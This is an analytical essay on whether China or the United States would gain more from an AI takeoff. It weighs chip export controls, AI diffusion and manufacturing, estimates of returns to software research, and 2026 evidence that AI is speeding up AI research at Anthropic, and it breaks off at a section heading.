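- The larger manufacturer gets AI that is good enough to run automated factories.
- It can convert its existing factories to make robots and the other things an automated economy needs.
- It is politically able to keep building at great speed.

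The first of these can hold even if software improves enormously, as long as the manufacturer reaches a similar level before factories start multiplying quickly. It fails in Forethought's rapid scenario, where the software explosion leads straight into fast industrial growth.

There is already some evidence that factories can be converted. Schmidt and Xu report that the cost of robot hardware has more than halved, helped by China's electric car industry, which uses many of the same motors, sensors and batteries. But a factory that makes car parts can't switch to making processors, so China's installed base helps it least in chips, where it is furthest behind.

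For a takeoff this decade, the most doubtful assumption is that China will have access to AI. Its models are probably good enough, or soon will be, but China also needs chips to run them. Fedasiuk estimates that by 2028 China could meet only a third of its demand for computing power. It might then be able to build more robots than it has the computing power to operate. The assumption becomes much safer in the 2030s if Chinese chip production grows as he expects.

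China's government may not be trying to build the most capable AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve a wide range of industries and services, and that they don't aim to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026).

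## The case that wide use of AI matters more than either

The goal that Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers fits a third position, which holds that a country gains from AI when its firms, hospitals and public offices use it to get more done. On this view, anyone willing to pay can eventually get models and chips, but the ability to use them well spreads slowly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the largest long-term benefits will go to countries that get from invention to widespread use, and that the United States won't win simply because OpenAI's models outscore DeepSeek's.

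### Manheim's dilemma

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk and policy, argued in 2025 that it matters little whether the United States brings chipmaking home, whether takeoff is fast or gradual. If takeoff is fast and comes before about 2028, any fab or power plant that a government starts now will open too late, and who has the chips is already settled. If AI instead develops gradually, adding between one and five percentage points to annual economic growth by 2030, models and chips will spread around the world before the extra growth gives any country a decisive advantage. Even with five extra points of growth a year, one economy would take about 14 years to double relative to another.

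The second half of the dilemma rests on the claim that chips tend to go where they earn the most. Manheim argued that an export ban works like a heavy tax, which raises the price and attracts smugglers. Companies can also rent computing power abroad. If Chinese manufacturers are free to automate their factories with AI agents and American ones are not, the Chinese firms will pay for the computing power and China will get the growth, wherever the chips were made. Manheim compared chips to oil. In his view, the long-term winners were the countries that used oil to build up their industry, and the companies that extracted and refined it mattered less. He therefore wanted governments to make power cheap and remove obstacles to using AI.

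### The years between soon and late

Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, replied that Manheim had left out the years in between. He thought China could probably catch up a good deal in chipmaking after 2035 but was much less likely to do so before then. He argued that export controls would matter a great deal for a takeoff between 2025 and 2035, and that the advantage they created might last beyond 2035.

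Wildeford also argued that a country's use of AI depends on its supply of chips, because every AI agent needs computing power to run. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, it can run ten times as many agents even when the models are equally good. A ban on chip exports can also be effective without stopping every shipment. Sanctions didn't stop Russia from exporting oil, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to sell each barrel for about $15–20 less than the world benchmark price.

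Manheim suggested that cheap Chinese electricity could make up for inefficient Chinese chips. Wildeford replied that chips are scarcer than power, as the AI Futures Project also argues, and pointed out that DeepSeek had spent much of 2025 trying and failing to train a model on Huawei's chips.

Erich Grunewald, another researcher on export controls, estimated that restrictions that began in 2025 could affect Chinese AI in 2027 if they covered chips and around 2030 if they covered chipmaking equipment. A ban on selling chips affects the buyer's AI within one or two years, the time the developer would have needed to install the chips and train a model on them. An equipment ban takes a few years longer because it first has to reduce the output of fabs.

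He also explained why renting is a poor substitute for owning. Developers want control over their data centres and certainty that they can keep using them. A Chinese developer that rents abroad has neither, because Washington could order the large American cloud companies to stop serving it, and in a conflict a government could seize the data centres on its territory. The shortage also affects ordinary Chinese firms, because they struggle to access American models and rely mostly on Chinese ones.

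Manheim conceded that dividing the future into "soon" and "late" was too simple. He accepted that chips aren't ordinary commodities, partly because a buyer can't check a finished chip for hidden back doors, and that renting them is harder than he had assumed. He came to think that export controls probably do matter, though he still doubted that policies to move chip production would. But he maintained that a restriction on equipment that starts to affect AI in 2030 is too late if takeoff comes in 2029.

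That last point is stronger now that Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Restrictions on chip sales could still affect a takeoff that soon, but new restrictions on equipment could not.

Events in 2026 partly supported each side. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese developers still train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign hardware, which they use through partners outside China. Manheim had predicted this kind of workaround, but it leaves those developers dependent on data centres that the United States could try to close to them, which was Grunewald's point. If takeoff happens in the next few years, Wildeford and Grunewald have the stronger argument.

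### How the United States overtook Britain

Manheim assumes that the country that uses a technology best gains the most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University has tested this idea against past industrial revolutions, most fully in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, come to be used throughout the economy, and depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt them.

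Ding argues that the countries that rose were the ones that spread a general-purpose technology through many industries, whether or not they had invented it. According to the usual account, a country rises instead by dominating a new industry, as Britain did with cotton textiles.

Ding's strongest example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. In his interview with Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he explains that Britain, France and Germany were all ahead of the United States in science and built very sophisticated machine tools. But American manufacturers used machine tools in far more industries and made interchangeable parts with them.

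Ding thinks the main reason was the supply of ordinary engineers. Britain trained too few, while Germany trained many but taught them theory and gave them few links with industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act funded universities in every state to teach practical subjects, including mechanics. Within a few decades the country went from fewer than 20 universities to more than 100, many of which trained engineers.

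Germany dominated the chemical industry, the most science-based industry of the time, and the best American chemists went there for their doctorates. But the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did, Ding says in the ECIPE podcast interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*. The United States turned its productive economy into military strength in the two world wars.

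Widespread use takes a long time because firms have to reorganise. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Factory owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines in much the same arrangement. They got the full benefit only when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory around the work. Electricity took about four decades to raise American productivity noticeably.

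Ding dates current AI technology to 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed how well deep learning could recognise images. He doesn't expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first. If AI took as long as electricity, the effect would come in the early 2050s. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he therefore urges the United States to prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. *Lab vs. Life* examines the argument of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

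The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest for the kind of AI this dispute is about. In Ding's account, the scarce input is people who know how to apply the technology. A machine tool couldn't train the mechanics who used it, so other people had to. An AI able to do any remote job could do the work of the engineer that a small firm in Iowa can't find. The firm would still have to rearrange its workshop, get permits and persuade its staff, so adoption would take time, but there is little reason to expect it to take 40 years.

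### Whether China is bad at adoption

Ding thinks the United States is well placed to lead in the wide use of AI. *China's AI Implementation Gap* (Ding 2024) argues that China is much better at producing AI than at spreading it. Most firms get AI through cloud services, and American firms' average rate of cloud use was over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd on a global index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. China's strict censorship also makes it harder to release chatbots to the public.

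The talent figures also favor the United States. Ding counted 159 universities in the United States that meet a low minimum standard for training average AI engineers, but only 29 in China. Company and university researchers in the United States also co-wrote more than twice as many AI papers as their counterparts in China.

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding about which race matters but disagrees about who is ahead, arguing that China "may already be years ahead" in using AI across factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, in a working paper summarised by the HBS AI Institute, also describe a Chinese strategy of treating AI mainly as an input to production. In one of their examples, Liuzhou's city government invested 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in the robot maker UBTECH to help bring its robots into the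 local car industry.

National policy has the same emphasis. In *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the academic Gong Ke says the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on adoption and mentions neither AGI nor chips. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes the plan's adoption goals as ambitious, but some of its priorities are odd, such as using AI in philosophy research.

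Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese developers also make adoption cheap by publishing their models and charging far less than foreign competitors. Other developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong argues that wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Publishing the models helps China's influence abroad but does less for its position relative to the United States, because American firms can download them too.

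The figures on users don't clearly show whether China or the United States is ahead in AI adoption. China Innovation Watch reports that 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up by 353 million in a year. It concludes that China is behind the United States, where a survey put adoption at 54.6% of working-age adults. But the Chinese percentage is a share of people of all ages. Only about two-thirds of Chinese people are of working age, so the two countries may be about level among working-age adults.

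Ding cares about intensive use, in which a firm changes how it works. An employee who experiments with ChatGPT doesn't count, and neither does a hospital that announces it has "integrated" DeepSeek for publicity. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports that data on productive use in China are much harder to find than user numbers. According to The Wire China, leading Chinese models have fewer regular users than American ones, but people who run downloaded copies are hard to count.

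Ding's evidence is more systematic than his critics', but much of it dates from 2020 or earlier, before China had good, cheap models or a national plan to spread them. China may well be ahead in using AI in the factories its government has singled out, but behind in ordinary small businesses.

China's leaders could accept somewhat worse models if China were ahead in using AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls this a "fast follow" strategy in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Under this strategy, China accepts models one or two years behind America's while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. The gap is now only about four months, so the strategy requires China to give up less than Alexander assumed. But he thinks it fails if American models become superintelligent while China's are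 still approaching that point, because a lead in drones and robots would then no longer matter much.

### When takeoff comes and how fast it goes

When takeoff begins and how fast AI improves afterwards are separate questions. A takeoff could start late and be over in months, or start soon and last ten years. Manheim's dilemma pairs an early takeoff with a fast one, as does much of the wider debate.

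The AI Futures Project expects an American win, but grants that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. By then China would have had time to build up its chip industry, and its energy advantage would count for more. The project expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 under weak export controls, but thought a strong lead could last until 2035 or later under strict ones. This argument depends on the date of the explosion and does not assume a slower one. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, likewise argues that the value of chip controls depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and what chips China can make by then.

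In a late but fast takeoff, AI might take over AI research in 2036 and complete the software explosion within six months. Nobody can build a fab in that time, so each country would have to use the chips it already had. Fedasiuk's projections imply that China would catch up in chip production in the early 2030s, so by 2036 it might have as many chips as the United States. If China pooled its chips in one national project while American companies divided theirs, the largest project in the world would be Chinese. China could therefore hold the small lead that a fast takeoff would turn into an enormous one.

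In an early but slow takeoff, AI might take over AI research in 2028 but speed up progress only a little, so that takeoff lasts until 2038. On Fedasiuk's figures, the United States would be making eight times as many chips as China at the start. Its four-month lead in models would matter little, because AI wouldn't improve much in that time. But its chips would let American firms run far more AI workers than Chinese firms for several years. If they used those years to automate their factories and offices, the United States might still be ahead when China's chip production caught up. Otherwise, the United States would have wasted its best advantage, and China would have the larger industrial base for the rest of the decade.

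The two cases also call for different export controls. Controls on chipmaking equipment matter most in a late takeoff, because they could keep China from catching up by 2036. In an early takeoff, controls on chip sales matter more at first, because they preserve the American advantage while it is largest.

Wide use of AI has time to matter in both cases. In the first, it can make a country richer before takeoff, and therefore able to buy more chips. In the second, it can build up the country's industry during takeoff. But ten years is only a quarter of the time electricity took to spread, so firms would have to adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies in Ding's historical cases. If takeoff is both early and fast, as the AI Futures Project expects, they would have almost no time to do so.

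## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

A takeoff that is over in months has to run mostly on chips that already exist. Whether that can happen depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find and how far extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. If these factors are unfavourable, AI would still speed up research for a while, but the leader would soon have to wait for more chips.

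### Why the threshold is one

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to software research, r, are λ divided by β.

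When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, I grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for I makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above one.

Suppose that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and that each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If r is 0.7, research effort has to grow 2.7 times (2 to the power 1/0.7) for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last. It only doubles, so the next doubling takes 35% longer. If r is 1.2, research effort only has to grow 1.8 times, so the next doubling takes 11% less time.

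| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 4.0 months | 2.7 months |
| Third | 5.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Fourth | 7.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Fifth | 9.8 months | 1.9 months |
| First ten together | 13 years | 19 months |

Ten doublings amount to about a thousandfold increase. With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 27.5 months. Economists call this a singularity, though real software would reach physical limits first.

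### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. If both tripled every year, r would be one.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who worked at Epoch AI, used several methods to estimate r for the free chess program Stockfish. Between 2013 and 2024, its programmers greatly reduced the computation it needs to play at a given level. The central estimate for r is about 0.83. Forethought reports that Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software range from 0.8 to 3.5.

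In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that each doubling of cognitive research input brings 1.2 doublings of output, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from progress in computer vision and adjust the result, partly because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks mainly at the cost of running a finished model, because that determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can support. Tadepalli combines this with data on training costs and estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year. The staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year, so the estimate of r is just above one. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, including two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence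 explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

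Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1, and the true uncertainty is larger than the ranges show, partly because it's often unclear whose work to count as research effort. For chess, one could count the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group usually grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

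AI companies added computing power as fast as they added staff, and used much of it for experiments. An estimate that divides progress by the growth in staff therefore credits staff alone with gains that also needed the extra chips. If chips account for half the gains, Tadepalli's 1.07 falls to about 0.5, well below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is less open to this objection because it is meant to measure the return on cognitive work alone.

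### Forethought's odds and physical limits

Based on evidence like this, Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with software and chip technology together, and 90% with all three loops. In the past, each doubling of the resources spent on hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, so returns could fall a long way and still exceed one doubling for each doubling of resources.

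Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, before reaching its limit. It guesses that developers will need about 10^29 operations to train the first AI that matches top human experts, while a person learns with about 10^24. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore gain five orders of magnitude, and Forethought guesses that another seven might be possible beyond that. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for progress after AI has taken over the research. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

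Forethought expects six orders of magnitude of improvement from chip technology. Designers could gain about two of these with current technology. To gain the rest, they would have to approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computation can use.

If software has as much room to improve as Forethought thinks, physical limits are unlikely to stop a software explosion early. Diminishing returns or a shortage of chips would probably stop it first.

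### How a fixed number of chips could cap the speed-up

During a software explosion the number of AI researchers multiplies while the chips available for experiments stay the same. Economists describe this kind of situation with a constant-elasticity production function. If labour and computing power matter equally today, it is:

research output = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's. ρ measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with C fixed at 1, output can never exceed ½ to the power 1/ρ.

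That ceiling is 32 times today's output if ρ is −0.2, but only four times if ρ is −0.5 and twice if ρ is −1. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the first case, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Epoch AI had argued that if labour and chips are complements, a software explosion can last only until chips run short, but it knew of no good estimate of when that would happen.

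Thirty times the current pace would still be extraordinary, but progress wouldn't stay that fast, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort can no longer rise to compensate. Suppose r is 1.2 when measured on labour and chips together, ρ is −0.2, and AI expands the workforce a thousandfold. Progress would begin at about ten times today's pace and slow from the start. It would be back to today's pace after about five doublings of efficiency, which would take a little over a year. For progress to accelerate from that starting point, r would have to be about five.

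The AI Futures Project's estimate is more favourable, with a thousandfold larger workforce speeding up progress 25-fold. We can't tell from this one figure where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. If speed rises as a fixed power of the workforce, a millionfold increase would make progress 625 times faster. But the speed-up could also level off at 30-fold.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed stock of chips doesn't put a low ceiling on software progress. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude since the early 2010s. If labour and chips were very poor substitutes, one of them should have become almost worthless without more of the other, and that doesn't seem to have happened. The usual reply is that models have grown too, so each useful experiment now needs far more computing power.

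### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour replaces chips. They collected data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how the companies responded when computing became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace one with the other should buy much more of whichever has become cheaper.

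They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Labour and chips are good substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. Their first estimate was 2.58, because computing had become much cheaper relative to wages and the companies had bought much more of it per employee.

The second estimate replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and σ was estimated at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

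The conditions for a software explosion depend on σ. If σ is above one, r only has to exceed one. If σ is exactly one, r has to be high enough to make up for the share of research that depends on chips. If that share is half, r has to exceed two. If σ is below one, each software improvement has to make the next one easier to find, by enough that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

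The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could badly distort the second estimate if the true ratio changed over the years, but would do no harm if it stayed the same.

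A value of zero is hard to believe anyway. The assumption about computing implies that each company could run about the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were doubling or tripling their staff annually. If additional researchers had been useless without more experiments, both companies would have been wasting most of the money they spent on hiring them. Some of the new employees worked on products, and the data don't count them separately, but there were probably too few of them to explain why staff grew so much faster than the number of experiments.

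Good researchers can also get more from the same chips. If they can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. AI that became steadily better at such predictions would make the fixed stock of chips less of a constraint. So labour and chips are probably complements to some degree, but not nearly as strictly as the second estimate implies.

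*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power their teams get and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

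### Methods that only pay off with more chips

Effective compute treats better software as equivalent to more chips, which may be too generous to software. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms helped large models more than small ones. In the main stage of training, efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore have produced gains only because computing power was also growing.

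In an extreme version of this, AI capability equals the computing power used for training, multiplied by either that computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If a company's chips stay fixed while its algorithms improve, capability rises only until the quality of the algorithms matches the computing power. After that, any better algorithms the AI researchers find won't help until the company gets more chips.

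Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. An AI working on existing chips might have to settle for smaller improvements.

AI might also improve only some parts of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing use to zero, the model would only be twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a time and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part.

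They also consider it plausible that AI will accelerate first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. In a race between countries, the leader could then have a software explosion and still lack AI that was much better at designing robots or running a factory. It would have a large lead on benchmarks but a smaller one in industry.

### Human bottlenecks and coordination

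The simplest models assume that AI already does all AI research. Until it does, the tasks left to people can hold back everything else. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in making AI cheaper to run from progress in the share of research tasks it can take over. Running more copies of a limited AI doesn't let it do tasks it is unable to do, just as a very large number of first-year computer science students couldn't replace one outstanding researcher.

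With Tadepalli's middle value for how well one task can replace another, unlimited AI labour could raise research capacity at most about sixfold while people still did half the tasks. If people did only a tenth of them, the limit would be over 350-fold, so the last tasks to be automated matter most.

In Tadepalli's simulations, AI becomes cheap quickly enough to sustain an explosion in 56% of cases and takes over tasks quickly enough in 85%. Both happen in 49%. This is very close to Forethought's 50%, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments and the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any human. Including the first would lower the 49%, and including the second would raise it. Measuring how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would be most useful, because knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty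 about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would currently accelerate by itself if each extra point that models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though they think it is rising.

Even a fully automated workforce has to divide up its work. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that two teams making the same discovery are no better than one. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make a sequence of them finish sooner.

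Trammell thinks better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If those tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual condition on r still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code, notes and experimental results immediately. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

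### When software doesn't have to do it alone

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that everything except software stays fixed. In its model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

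The model uses a table of how strongly each input, such as software or chips, speeds up its own growth and that of the others. Growth is explosive if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of these effects combined, is greater than one. For example, suppose that 1% better software raises monthly progress in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, and that 1% better chips raise monthly progress in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. If only software improved, its growth rate would fall, because its monthly progress would grow more slowly than the software itself. But if both improve by 1%, monthly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

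In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

This makes explosive growth more likely, but it doesn't necessarily help the country with the best models. Six years is long enough to build new fabs, and part of the growth comes from hardware and the wider economy. If r is below one and feedback from hardware and the wider economy makes up the difference, the result is closer to a full-stack explosion than to a software-only one.

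### The values each side needs

The AI Futures Project's 25-fold speed-up shows how much depends on r. Suppose progress starts at 25 times today's pace, at which efficiency triples every year, and chips don't slow it any further. The table shows how long two different gains would take.

| r | Three orders of magnitude | Six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 4 months | 14 months |
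| 1.0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 2.5 months |

The shortest times are unrealistic because training a single frontier model takes about three months. But the comparison suggests that the software case doesn't need r above one. With a start this fast, an r of 0.9 would still give the leader an enormous gain in little more than a year. An r of 0.7 produces something like Forethought's bumpy scenario, in which software gains about three orders of magnitude and then slows.

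The software case also depends on chips being a weak bottleneck. If labour and chips matter equally at the start, the substitution parameter ρ has to be about −0.1 or higher for research output on a fixed stock of chips to reach even a thousand times today's level. Better methods also have to work on the chips the leader already has, with room for at least a millionfold improvement.

The manufacturing case holds if even one of these conditions fails badly. An r of 0.7 would be enough, and so would a ρ of −0.2, even with r at 1.2. Both values are well within the range of the evidence. So are the values required for the software case, but several of them must hold at once.

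## How fast AI research is speeding up in practice

AI is already speeding up AI research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025. A software explosion depends on how fast they would improve if the company couldn't add chips, which is much less clear.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what those models classify as leading a piece of work.

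The 26% is a share of the work, so the gain in speed could be different. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would get about 35% more done. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But companies probably hand over the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer to automate than the first.

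Claude's research judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Tracking how quickly finished models improve is a more direct way to measure speed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, did this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount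 and use of AI.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes models the company hasn't released. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

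The result depends on the choice of models and tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Outsiders can't follow all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

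Anthropic's estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, it called the gain from AI significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

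METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the same one-off gain about a year later, and AI assistance had little to do with it. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models, reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power when models answer questions.

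This would help explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other companies. It doesn't fit METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause, but the evidence for that judgement is redacted. Anthropic's next few models should help show whether this was a one-off gain, after which they would improve at a steady rate, or a feedback loop, which would make them improve faster and faster.

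### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), starting from the fact that software is only one of the two sources of effective compute.

Doubling the early-2025 pace of tenfold a year means growing a hundredfold a year. If chips still contribute a little over threefold, software has to improve about 30-fold a year instead of threefold, which is three times its old speed. Cotra estimates that software progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

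If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments stays on its old trend, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of a two- to threefold speedup therefore takes four to nine times as much. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises this to about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

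Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm the estimate. But in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

The amount of code a company writes is no better a guide. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as fast.

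### Why OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster

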